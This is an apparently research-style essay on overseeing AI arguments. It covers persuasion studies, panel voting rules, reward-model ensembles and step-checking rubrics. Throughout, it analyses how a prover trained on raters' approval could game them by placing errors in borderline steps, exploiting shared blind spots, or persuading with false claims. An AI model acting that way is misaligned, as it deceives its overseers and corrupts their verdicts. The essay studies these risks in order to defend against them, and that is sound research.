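When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7 percent of the time with Claude and 35.4 percent with a human. When the persuader argued for the right answer, they chose it 88.6 percent of the time with Claude and 85.1 percent with a human. People could often tell good advice from bad, but less well when it came from the model. Claude's influence weakened over the ten questions as people found it unreliable. People who rate a model's arguments during its training might not discover that it is unreliable, because nobody can tell them which arguments misled them when the answers are unknown.

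*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with stronger human opponents across 18,978 conversations. In the main studies, people rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation. The models moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a test with real money, a model raised people's donations by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, while canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

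Much of this advantage seems to come from the models writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People were also poor at detecting falsehood, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

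A prover couldn't rely on this volume if raters checked one step at a time, because each rater would see only a few premises and a conclusion. But the restricted model still persuaded people as well as coached champion debaters did, so short messages don't guarantee safety. The questions were about policy and had no right answers, and the researchers prompted the models to persuade instead of training them on raters' approval of their arguments. The results therefore show a capability that a prover could use, but they don't measure false approval.

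Among people who answered again after a median of ten months, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters for elections, but it would do little to protect a training process, where a rater's verdict counts as soon as it is given.

It is less clear whether a prover would gain by adapting to particular raters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting results. One experiment found that messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were much more persuasive. A larger one found that fitting messages had only small effects, and the researchers attributed persuasiveness to the amount of factual content instead. Neither experiment concerned inference steps. For these, knowing that a rater is lenient about what people mean might help a prover more than knowing her personality.

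### Whether errors gather where raters disagree

None of these experiments measured whether a prover's errors are concentrated in steps that careful raters disagree about. Kirchner and colleagues used a model to score parts of solutions, and Wen and colleagues collected verdicts on whole answers. Wen and colleagues found that two people's verdicts on the same program correlated at only 0.63, but didn't examine whether people disagreed more about wrong programs than right ones. Park and colleagues had one reader for each piece of reasoning, so they couldn't observe disagreement about any single piece.

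Averages can't show whether individual steps are borderline. If readers notice omissions 40 percent of the time, each omission might divide readers 40 to 60, or everyone might notice four omissions in ten and nobody might notice the rest. The steps are borderline only in the first case. Wen and colleagues' finding that people approved 65 percent of wrong answers is ambiguous in the same way. To tell these cases apart, researchers need many verdicts on the same step.

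### A direct test

Such a test could use questions that later evidence has settled, for instance insurance claims in which someone eventually confessed. The researchers would give the prover and the raters only the earlier evidence. Unlike in the reading benchmark, the correct answers would not depend on anyone's opinion about which inferences are valid.

The proposed experiment would use three copies of one prover: one left unchanged, one trained on raters' approval and one trained on correct answers. The third copy would show which changes come from reinforcement learning in general. All three would answer the same new questions with arguments in tree form. Training may change which questions a copy gets wrong, so most of the analysis would use questions that all three got wrong.

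Next, people who know the full facts would mark each premise and intermediate conclusion as true or false, without judging whether any conclusion follows from its premises. This would locate the bad steps, such as step 2 of the hall argument. Arguments with a false premise would be counted separately, because a prover may move its errors into the premises.

Fifty or more new raters would then judge each bad step alone, without a tight time limit and without knowing which copy wrote it. For an acceptance rate near 50 percent, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 raters, compared with about 22 with five. Raters would also judge a sample of good steps from the same questions, because correct arguments contain borderline steps too.

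The table gives invented results for 100 bad steps from the untrained copy and two possible outcomes for the copy trained on approval.

| Acceptance rate of bad step | Before training | After, if errors gather in borderline steps | After, if errors move to steps that nearly everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 75 | 40 | 40 |
| 20–80% | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Above 80% | 5 | 10 | 40 |

Raters approve more bad steps than before in both outcomes, so a study that recorded only average approval might not distinguish the two. The first outcome would support the argument about borderline steps if the shift were much smaller for good steps and for the copy trained on correct answers. In the second outcome, disagreement between raters would be little help in finding the errors.

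Raters also disagree about steps that are merely hard, so difficulty needs a separate control. The researchers could show some raters the same step with every calculation worked out and the relevant passages marked, but with no new premises. If the disagreement largely disappears, the step was hard rather than borderline. Similarly, rewording every step neutrally would show how much of any change was due to a more confident tone.

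The researchers would need about 290 bad steps from each copy, ideally from different questions, to detect a rise in the borderline share from 20 to 30 percent with the usual statistical standards. Rating each of these steps and an equal number of good steps 50 times would take 87,000 ratings across the three copies, less than a fifth of what Nie and colleagues collected for ChaosNLI. Finding several hundred settled cases and people who know the facts of each would probably cost more.

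## Panels of raters: majority, unanimity and the strictest rater

When a single rater judges step 2 of the hall argument, the verdict depends on whether that rater happens to be lenient about remarks like Priya's. Developers can reduce this element of chance by asking several raters and combining their verdicts. Suppose they pick *n* raters at random, and the raters judge a step with acceptance rate *a* without consulting one another. The probability that the step passes is then

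- a, with one rater;
- Σ C(n, k) aᵏ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k above n/2, if a majority must accept, where n is odd and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n;
- aⁿ, if all n raters must accept.

| Acceptance rate | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 15% | 1% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% | 8% |
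| 70% | 70% | 84% | 98% | 17% |
| 97% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

A majority vote estimates whether more than half the population would accept the step, and a larger panel makes the estimate more accurate. Enlarging the panel therefore makes a bad step less likely to pass if 40 percent of raters would accept it, but more likely to pass if 60 percent would. Step 2, which 70 percent of raters would accept, would almost always pass a majority vote on a panel of 25.

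In the earlier example of 1,000 wrong arguments, raters accept 5 percent of the 900 with a plain error and 60 percent of the 100 with a bad borderline step. If all arguments of the same kind have the same acceptance rate, the rules let through the following numbers of wrong arguments.

| Rule | Plain errors | Borderline steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Majority of 5 | 1 | 68 | 69 |
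| Majority of 25 | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| All 5 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Unanimity cuts false approvals from 105 to 8, and nearly all of the remaining ones are borderline. The borderline share of false approvals is a poor guide to how well a rule works, because it rises even when the number of false approvals falls sharply. A majority vote among 25 raters does worse than one among five, because the smaller panel already stops nearly all the plain errors.

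These figures change if the 60 percent is only an average. Suppose raters accept 50 of the 100 bad steps 95 percent of the time and the other 50 only 25 percent of the time. Five raters who must all agree then pass about 39 of the 100 instead of 8, nearly all from the first 50. Training against such a panel strongly rewards a prover for finding errors that almost everyone accepts.

### The price of unanimity

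Unanimity also blocks good steps. A good step that 97 percent of raters accept passes a unanimous panel of five 86 percent of the time. An argument of ten such steps passes 22 percent of the time (0.97⁵⁰). With 25 raters, it would pass about once in 2,000 attempts.

Careless mistakes add to the problem. On the easy items that Nie and colleagues used to check their raters, individual accuracy levelled off at around 92 percent. If raters made mistakes at the same rate on good steps, all five would pass a given step 66 percent of the time and a whole ten-step argument 1.5 percent of the time. Asking raters to confirm each rejection on a second reading would remove some of these mistakes, but not the rejections that come from a stricter view of when a step follows.

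Requiring unanimity, like limiting total doubt, encourages the prover to merge several moves into one step, which would undo much of the benefit of checking steps separately.

A rule between majority and unanimity can be a better compromise. If four of five raters must accept each step, a ten-step argument whose steps each have a 97 percent acceptance rate passes 92 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent under unanimity. But a bad step with a 60 percent acceptance rate passes 34 percent of the time instead of 8 percent. If 20 of 25 raters must accept, the good argument passes 99.9 percent of the time and the bad step 3 percent. This rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than requiring five raters to be unanimous, but it needs 250 judgments for the ten steps instead of 50.

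No threshold solves the problem of good steps that many people distrust, because under every rule here a step with a higher acceptance rate is more likely to pass. The inference from Priya's remark, at 70 percent, is therefore always more likely to pass than the far more reliable inference from the unset alarm, at 60 percent. Requiring unanimity widens the relative gap. A panel of five that must agree unanimously passes the inference from the remark 17 percent of the time and the one from the alarm 8 percent, a ratio of about 2.2, compared with 1.2 for a single rater.

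### One strict rater or a veto for everyone

Under the *strictest-rater rule*, a step passes only if the rater who is strictest about that step accepts it. Requiring a panel to be unanimous has this effect, because whoever is strictest about a step can veto it. Asking only one panel member would take fewer judgments, but it gives the same results only if that person is the strictest about every step.

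Suppose Ruth distrusts inferences from what people say but readily accepts inferences from their habits, and Omar does the opposite. If Ruth is the only rater, she blocks the argument from Priya's remark, but a prover trained against her can learn to rely on habits, including unreliable ones like volunteers usually returning borrowed keys. If Omar is the only rater, the prover would learn to rely on remarks. A panel of both would block both kinds of step, including the sound inference from the alarm, and the committee might get no answer.

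Many splits between real raters remained after Pavlick and Kwiatkowski corrected for each rater's general leniency, which suggests that no one rater is strictest everywhere. To confirm this, researchers would need to follow individual raters across many steps of different kinds. A developer who found that two or three raters raised most of the justified objections could then use a smaller panel, provided the prover did not change its arguments in response.

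### Condorcet's theorem and shared blind spots

The usual argument for larger panels comes from the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the voters' errors are independent, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 68 percent of the time in a group of five and 85 percent in a group of 25.

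Raters can work alone and still violate the assumption of independent errors, because the same steps may mislead all of them. Suppose raters judge 60 percent of steps correctly on average. On three quarters of the steps, 75 percent of raters are correct, but on the remaining quarter only 15 percent are. The majority vote of a very large panel will be right on the first group and wrong on the second, so its accuracy approaches 75 percent instead of 100. If training then leads the prover to use misleading steps 60 percent of the time, the panel's accuracy falls to 40 percent, and adding raters makes no difference.

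Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much panels of language models lose in this way. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI. A label counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of the 100 human raters. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth with the formula

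n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. On the MNLI items φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the MNLI items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model and about 94 percent predicted for independent voters of the same quality. On SNLI, the best model beat the panel, 84.2 percent to 77.7. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine gave the same label, it was right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent that independence would imply. Kohli also tried more elaborate ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate models more weight, but these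 recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy, even with access to the right answers.

Kohli's figures for human raters on the three collections are higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. If these also refer to panels of nine, people share fewer errors than the models do. But the majority human answer is treated as the right one here, so a mistake that most people make would not count as an error. The figures therefore can't show how well a human panel would judge inferences that mislead most readers.

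Other panels of models have similar limits. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling data for online shops, estimates that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Unlike most of Kohli's panels, this one clearly outperformed each of its members. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when they all agreed. Varying the model family, the prompt or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

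Errors that fool every rater are rarer than errors that fool most of them, but a unanimous verdict that a step is sound is weaker evidence after the prover's long training than before it. *When Consensus Acquits* describes a similar problem in courts whose judges someone may have captured. A captured court and an honest one are hardest to tell apart when all the judges agree, whereas a dissent is evidence that they are still judging for themselves. The paper defends a rule it finds in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict leads to acquittal. Nobody has captured the raters of a prover's steps, but a prover that has learned their common blind spots could get the same unanimous verdicts. Rejecting every unanimously approved step would still be absurd, because most of them are good.

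### Raters who think about the voting rule

The calculations so far assume that raters vote as they privately judge. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, show that a unanimity rule can give jurors a reason to vote against their private judgment. A juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who considers only that case may conclude that the others have good evidence of guilt, and vote to convict despite her own doubts. In their model, unanimity can lead to high rates of both false convictions and false acquittals, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

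The same reasoning could affect a panel of five raters. Suppose half of all steps are good, and each rater privately judges a step correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. One rater has doubts about a step, but her rejection matters only if the other four accept it. If those four vote as they judge, their acceptances together with her own doubt favour the step by odds of

(0.7/0.3)⁴ × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 12.7 to 1.

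She would therefore do better to accept it. But if every rater reasons like this, she can no longer learn much from the four acceptances, and the panel loses the objections that unanimity was supposed to protect.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested this theory with groups of three or six people. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts, but the groups' final decisions did not match its predictions. Developers can guard against such voting in a simple way that courts can't, by paying each rater for the accuracy of her own verdicts on steps with known answers and not telling her how they combine the votes.

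### Persuading a group

A panel that reads a prover's argument, like a jury, does not choose the evidence it is given. Economists have studied how a persuader who selects the evidence can exploit a voting rule. In the basic model, the persuader designs a test whose result she cannot falsify. The voters know how she designed it, update their beliefs correctly, and vote.

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, give an example with three voters, A, B and C, and a proposal that needs two votes. One of them, equally likely to be any of the three, would gain 1.1 from the proposal, and the other two would each lose 1. Without more information, each voter expects to lose 0.3, so all three vote against it. If they knew who would gain, the two losers would vote against it. But a politician can run a test that reveals only one loser. If the test names C, then A and B each have an even chance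 of gaining 1.1 or losing 1. They expect to gain 0.05, so they vote in favour. The test always names somebody, so the proposal always passes, and every voter is worse off on average than without the test.

A prover could similarly win over a different majority for each wrong answer. One argument might rely on a remark that only Ruth and her allies would reject, and another on a habit that only Omar and his allies would reject. Both arguments would pass under majority rule. Requiring unanimity would stop them, as it would stop the proposal in the example.

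Voters in that example want different things, whereas raters should all want to accept true conclusions and reject false ones. Alonso and Câmara also consider voters who would agree if they knew all the facts and who rank the possible situations in the same order, but who need different amounts of evidence. Even then, the persuader's influence can make a majority strictly worse off under majority rule. These voters all prefer unanimity to any other rule because it forces the persuader to provide better evidence.

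For example, suppose a conclusion is true in 30 percent of cases. Two lenient raters accept it when they are at least 60 percent sure, a strict rater accepts it only when at least 90 percent sure, and all three see the same evidence. Under majority rule, the persuader does best with evidence that wins approval in every case where the conclusion is true, and in as many false cases as possible while leaving the lenient raters 60 percent sure. The conclusion is then approved in 50 percent of all cases, made up of the 30 percent where it is true and another 20 percent where it is false. Under unanimity, the evidence must also leave the strict rater 90 percent sure, so the conclusion is approved in only about 33 percent of all cases, and the share where it is approved but false falls from 20 percent to about 3.3 percent.

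Bardhi and Guo (2018) prove a general version of this in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*. When voters would agree if they knew the facts, a persuader who needs unanimous consent does exactly as well as if the most demanding voter were the only one, so adding voters never helps the persuader. The more lenient voters benefit from the most demanding voter's presence because they get better evidence than they would have insisted on.

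Bardhi and Guo find that once a single dissent can no longer block approval, a persuader who can send each voter a different private message based on everyone's situation can make approval certain. In nearly every case, she recommends approval to more voters than she needs, so no single vote decides the result. In the rare cases where one vote does decide it, the project is usually good, so a voter who considers only those cases follows the recommendation. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, find similarly that in large elections decided by majority, where Condorcet's conclusion would otherwise hold, a persuader who adds information can bring about any outcome in some equilibrium, without knowing the voters' preferences in detail.

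These last two results assume that voters consider when their vote would matter, so they may not apply to raters who only judge the step itself. The results for unanimity are more relevant, but they assume that the same voter is always the most demanding and that voters draw correct conclusions from the evidence. A rater who doesn't notice that "everything" might leave out the door is not demanding about step 2, even if she wants to be very sure before accepting a conclusion. Requiring unanimity does not help if every rater overlooks the same gap.

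### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can train a prover on several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and combine their scores much as they would combine raters' votes. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), Coste and colleagues tried several ways of combining the scores in 2023. One of them, worst-case optimisation, applies the strictest-rater rule to numerical scores by rewarding each answer with the lowest score that any model in the ensemble gives it.

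Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of five reward models on dialogue and summaries. They trained five language models from scratch, differing only in their random seeds, and turned each into five reward models for each task. The 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built from different language models each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the tasks. Training a language model against one of the reward models increased the disagreement between reward models further.

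All the ensembles did better than single reward models, and those whose members came from different starting points did best. But taking the minimum score worked less well overall than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. These were small reward models from 2023, so the ranking might not hold for today's models or for human raters.

Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be on a common level. Training a reward model only on comparisons doesn't ensure this, because the model can add the same amount to its scores for all answers to a question without changing any comparison. If one model happens to score everything low, the minimum will mostly follow that model, even when another model's score reflects a more serious objection. The panel then works more like one strict rater than a veto for everyone. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained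 the models to keep their scores on a common level.

One of their tasks comes close to judging inference steps. Reward models trained on sentence pairs to judge whether one statement follows from another were used to judge whether summaries followed from the source text. Training against these reward models made the summaries too short, since a shorter summary makes fewer claims that a checker could reject. Training against reward models that judged the general quality of summaries made them too long. The ensembles prevented neither fault, because all the models in each ensemble shared the same preference.

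Later methods try to reduce the computation ensembles need or make them more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys several, including averaging the parameters of several reward models and combining specialised components within a single model. Worst-case ensembles remain a standard baseline, as in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which uses one with five reward models. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a model against an adversarially chosen reward that is correlated with the available one, rather than against the lowest of a few scores, and reports better worst-case performance than earlier methods in several environments. The worst case then depends less on which reward models the developers trained, but this doesn't show how a prover would do against human raters.

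There is also now more theory about when averaging works. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy reward is close enough to the true one, improvements on the proxy carry over, and uses this to explain why averaging over separate training runs helps. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the errors that averaging leaves behind. In a simple version of their model, each judge's error on an answer has a part that all judges share and a part of its own. With *J* judges, the variance of the average error is

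Var(shared) + Var(own)/J.

If the judges' shared variance is 1 and each judge's own variance is 4, the variance of their average falls from 5 with one judge to 1.8 with five and 1.04 with 100, but never below 1. Disagreement between the judges reflects only their own variance, which averaging reduces, and not the shared variance. A panel can therefore agree closely while all its members make the same large mistake.

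Searching over many drafts makes the remaining error more harmful. When a model writes *K* drafts and submits the one with the highest average score, Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on how much that score overstates the draft's quality grows in proportion to √(log K), so going from ten drafts to 1,000 multiplies the limit by about 1.7. Their analysis covers average scores, so it doesn't establish how much a model would gain from searching when any one rater can veto a draft.

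Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge gives an extra point to arguments in a confident tone, the scores look exactly as they would if confident arguments really were one point better. Only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases. Researchers often use a single stronger model, but its random mistakes then look like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab recommend comparing the panel with two outside measures that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate model. For a prover's arguments, an exact check could come from cases like the theft at the hall, if someone later establishes whether the thief had a key.

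## Written criteria and unstated premises

Panels deal with disagreement after raters have judged a step, but developers can also try to reduce it beforehand by telling raters what standard to apply. A rater who is told only that the conclusion must "follow" has to choose her own standard, and two people who disagree about step 2 of the hall argument may have chosen different ones.

### Scoring a step against a checklist

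Weir and colleagues wrote RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment) to give raters a common standard. They took its main ideas from informal logic, the study of arguments in everyday language. On this view, a good argument has premises that are relevant, acceptable to the audience and together sufficient to make the conclusion reasonable to believe. Raters first score each premise from 1 to 5 on three scales:

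- *relevance*: how much the premise helps to support the conclusion;
- *factuality*: how true it is;
- *redundancy*: how much it adds to the other premises, with 5 for entirely new information.

Raters then score the whole step from 1 to 5 for *sufficiency*, and a step passes with a 4 or 5. Raters could easily differ over what deserves a 4, so more than 30 conditions tie the score to particular faults, most of them by setting a maximum.

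| Fault | Highest sufficiency score |
|---|---|
| Any logical error | 2 |
| A premise that restates the conclusion | 2 |
| Two or more of: a redundant premise, an untrue one, an irrelevant one, missing information | 2 |
| A premise with 2 or less for factuality or relevance | 3 |
| A gap that a ten-year-old would not fill | 3 |
| A gap that a ten-year-old would fill | 4 |
| A premise with 3 or less on any scale | 4 |

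One of the steps they scored answers a school science question about which process best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide:

- Changes in the Grand Canyon's landscape include becoming wider.
- Erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape.
- The Grand Canyon is a landscape.
- So erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide.

The conclusion is true, and all three premises scored 5 for factuality. The third premise scored only 3 for relevance, because the step loses little without it. That fault alone would still allow a 4. But nothing in the premises connects erosion with widening, and the two faults together bring the step down to 2. (The written explanation calls the third premise redundant, although its redundancy score is 5.)

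The step should fail even though its answer is right. Another option in the question was "deposition", the build-up of sediment, which can also change a landscape. If we replace "erosion" with "deposition", the premises are still true but the conclusion is false. A rater who already knows that erosion widened the canyon may fill in the missing link without noticing that the step omits it.

### How far the checklist brought raters together

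Weir and colleagues measured their raters' agreement before the raters discussed any disputed scores, then compared it with agreement in two earlier collections of steps written by language models. Raters for those collections had much looser instructions, essentially to judge whether the reasoning went wrong.

| Collection | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| RDTE | 79% | 0.53 |
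| Steps from Entailer, an earlier reasoning system | 70% | 0.34 |
| Steps from GPT-3 | 61% | 0.31 |

At an alpha of 0.53, the RDTE raters still disagreed 47 percent as often as they would have by chance. The raw agreement rate looks better partly because most steps failed. In the end 27 percent of steps passed, and two people who each passed steps at random at that rate would agree 61 percent of the time.

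The checklist may not account for all of the improvement either. The three collections contain different steps, and the RDTE raters were four of the paper's authors, who had worked out the conditions together on practice examples. People who had no part in writing the list might agree less. The authors attribute the vast majority of their disagreements to human error, such as overlooking a condition. But they reached that view by discussing the disputed items among themselves, and one person may persuade another in such a discussion even when neither has made a mistake.

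The low pass rate also needs careful interpretation. About three quarters of the steps that ChatGPT and GPT-4 proposed failed, but some of these steps argued for wrong answers, and 49 percent of all steps had at least one irrelevant premise. Weir and colleagues penalise irrelevant premises because these waste effort when a program searches for a proof. A developer worried about false approval would care more about whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

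The results are partly reassuring on that point. No step for a wrong answer to a science question passed. Some steps for wrong answers to questions about more obscure facts from Wikipedia did pass, because raters did not score factuality on those questions and the conclusions would have followed if the premises had been true. However, the science questions were at school level, so the raters probably knew most of the answers and could look for a fault whenever the conclusion was wrong. People overseeing a stronger system would often not know the answers.

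Better evidence that the criteria track truth comes from a program that answers questions by building entailment trees. Weir and colleagues had GPT-4 score thousands of steps by the RDTE criteria and trained smaller models on those scores. When these models filtered the program's steps, it answered 79.2 percent of science questions correctly, compared with 72.8 percent when the filters were not trained on the scores. On the Wikipedia questions, accuracy rose from 46.1 to 51.3 percent. But the model that proposed the steps was not trained to get past the filter. A prover rewarded for passing could learn which gaps the criteria don't cover.

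### Agreement and accuracy

To apply the checklist to step 2, the committee would ask whether a ten-year-old would take "everything" to include the door. If so, the step can score 4 and pass, and if not, it can score at most 3. Lenient and strict raters could easily disagree about the answer to that question too.

Developers could write a narrower rule, for example that a general remark about having finished never shows that someone did a particular task. If every rater applied it, the acceptance rate of step 2 would fall from 70 percent to zero and the disagreement would disappear, but the raters would not be right more often. With a reliability of 50 percent, they were wrong half the time before the rule, mostly by accepting false conclusions. Under the rule, they would still be wrong half the time, but every mistake would be a false rejection. If the rule were instead to accept all such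 remarks, every mistake would be a false approval.

A rule improves accuracy when it matches how reliable the inference is. If remarks like Priya's were right 90 percent of the time, a rule to accept them would cut the raters' errors from 34 percent to 10 percent. Whoever writes the rules therefore needs evidence of how often each kind of inference is correct, which agreement among raters does not provide.

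Shared criteria don't guarantee agreement. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains AI systems that search for documents before answering, using a language model's labels for each step. Checkers then applied the same written criteria as that model. Their agreement with it, corrected for chance (kappa, where 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps. The paper attributes the low agreement to the subjectivity of deciding whether a piece of reasoning adds "new useful information". Readers can therefore disagree about the wording of written criteria as much as about the step itself.

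### A third label for doubtful steps

Developers can let raters mark a step as doubtful instead of making them accept or reject it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI did this for mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They published PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels for steps in model-written solutions. Raters could label a step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral reserved for ambiguous cases, such as a step that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The developers could decide later whether to count neutral steps as good or bad.

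Suppose a reward model trained on these labels gives a step a 60 percent chance of being positive, 30 percent of being neutral and 10 percent of being negative. The step scores 0.9 if neutral counts as good and 0.6 if it counts as bad. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores in each solution and picked the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2 percent of problems when neutral counted as good and 77.4 percent when it counted as bad, a difference of four problems. When they used the lowest step score instead of the product, counting neutral as bad did better by one problem.

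The choice might matter more for ordinary arguments, since mathematics has fewer borderline steps. The neutral label also did not reliably record doubt. The labelling instructions describe a neutral step as correct and easy to verify but making no progress towards the solution, so a statement that merely repeats the problem would qualify even though nobody would dispute it. A neutral label can also come from a rater who has doubts, but people who disagree about a step are often fairly sure of their answers. A lenient rater could mark step 2 positive and a strict one negative, and neither label would show that the step was borderline.

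Raters for PRM800K also saw the correct final answer to each problem, which would be impossible when nobody knows the answer. Most joined only after matching the researchers' own labels at least 75 percent of the time on a screening test. Such a test raises agreement partly by excluding people who apply a different standard.

Lightman and colleagues could postpone the decision because they used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. In training, a neutral step has to receive some reward. If it counts as good, a prover can gain by moving its errors into steps that raters find ambiguous. If it counts as bad, the prover loses reward for honest arguments that need such steps, such as the argument from the unset alarm.

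### Writing out the missing premise

Another remedy is to require the prover to write down any *bridging premise*, an unstated assumption that makes the conclusion follow strictly once it is added. For example, only seven of 100 raters judged that the woman on the bench in ChaosNLI, who is wearing headphones, was definitely listening to music. If the prover added the premise that anyone wearing headphones is listening to music, the conclusion would follow by even the strictest standard.

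But the new premise is false, because people also wear headphones to make calls or block out noise. The doubt has moved from the step to the premise. If the prover weakens the premise to "most people wearing headphones are listening to music", the premise may well be true, but the step then shows only that the woman is probably listening to music.

The same thing happens when the committee asks the prover to complete step 2.

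| Added premise | Does "Priya locked the door" now follow strictly? | How the committee could assess the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone whose job is to lock up, and who says she has seen to everything, has locked the door | Yes | Look for an evening when this failed |
| Such people have usually locked the door | No, it is only likely | Count past evenings |
| "Everything" included the door, and Priya had done all that she said she had | Yes | Ask Priya what she meant and what she did |
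| If the premises of step 2 are true, then Priya locked the door | Yes | Judge step 2 again |

The last premise can be added to any step, and it gives raters no new information. A developer who rewarded strict steps without also having someone judge the premises would make false approval easier, since the prover could make any bad step valid by adding such a premise. RDTE's penalty for restating the conclusion might not prevent this, because the added premise restates the whole step as an if-then statement.

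Judging premises may not be easier than judging steps. In the REVEAL data from Jacovi and colleagues, agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.49 on whether a Wikipedia passage supported a stated fact and 0.46 on inferences. The figures are not strictly comparable, because raters had more labels to choose from for facts, but they give little reason to expect raters to stop disagreeing once the prover has written down its assumptions.

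### Carroll's tortoise

If a rater still doubts the step after the prover has added a premise, the prover could add another. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue from 1895, shows why this cannot go on settling the matter. The Tortoise picks out a short argument from Euclid and has Achilles write it down:

- (A) If two things both equal a third, they equal one another.
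- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle both equal a third thing.
- (Z) So those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't accept that if they are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to grant this and writes it down as a further premise, C. The Tortoise agrees to C, but points out that Z follows only if one also grants that when A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes this down as D, and soon has to add E. Months later he is still writing, and the Tortoise expects several million more steps.

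A premise is something a person accepts as true, while an inference is a move from what she accepts to something else. Each time Achilles turns the move into a premise, he needs a new move from the longer list to Z. So however many premises a prover writes out, a rater must at some point judge that the conclusion follows from them. A proof checker such as Lean avoids the regress because it applies its rules of inference without requiring each use of a rule to be stated as another premise.

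In practice, the regress need not trouble the committee for long. The Tortoise refuses a step that almost nobody would refuse, and Achilles says that anyone who failed to see it would be remarkably obtuse. A prover can stop adding premises once the remaining inference is as plain as the one Achilles defends. But an instruction to "state every assumption" doesn't specify where that point is, so developers still need a standard for which inferences need no further support.

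### When a written premise helps

Writing the premise down still helps people investigate the doubt. When the assumption in step 2 is unstated, a rater can only consult her own sense of what people mean. Once the prover has written that "everything" included the door, the committee can ask Priya, who may well say she was thinking of the chairs. If the prover relies on a claim about what usually happens, the caretaker can check how often he found the door unlocked after such a remark. That would give the committee an estimate of the step's reliability, which votes on the wording cannot provide.

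Readers may also notice a false premise more easily than a missing one, just as people in Park and colleagues' experiment noticed invented details more often than omissions. But those details were not bridging premises, and a plausible generalisation about headphones could be harder to spot. Researchers could test this directly by giving raters the same bad steps with and without the bridging premise and comparing how many they accept in each version.

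General premises also have the advantage of applying to more than one case. If a prover writes that anyone who reports having "seen to everything" has locked up, it must defend that claim for other volunteers and other evenings, and one counterexample refutes it. If the prover needs the opposite claim in another argument, anyone who compares the two arguments can see the conflict. A critic can attack the written claim directly and can also point out assumptions the prover left unwritten.

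Each added premise takes raters time to judge and, under a unanimity rule, gives them another chance to block a good argument. Looking up a premise may also require inference. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 claims that raters had found unsupported by the retrieved Wikipedia passages. Of these, 21 were correct, and for 13 of the 21 the passage was relevant but the reader needed more reasoning or background knowledge to connect it with the claim. In one case, the reader had to know that "ACM" stands for the Association for Computing Machinery.

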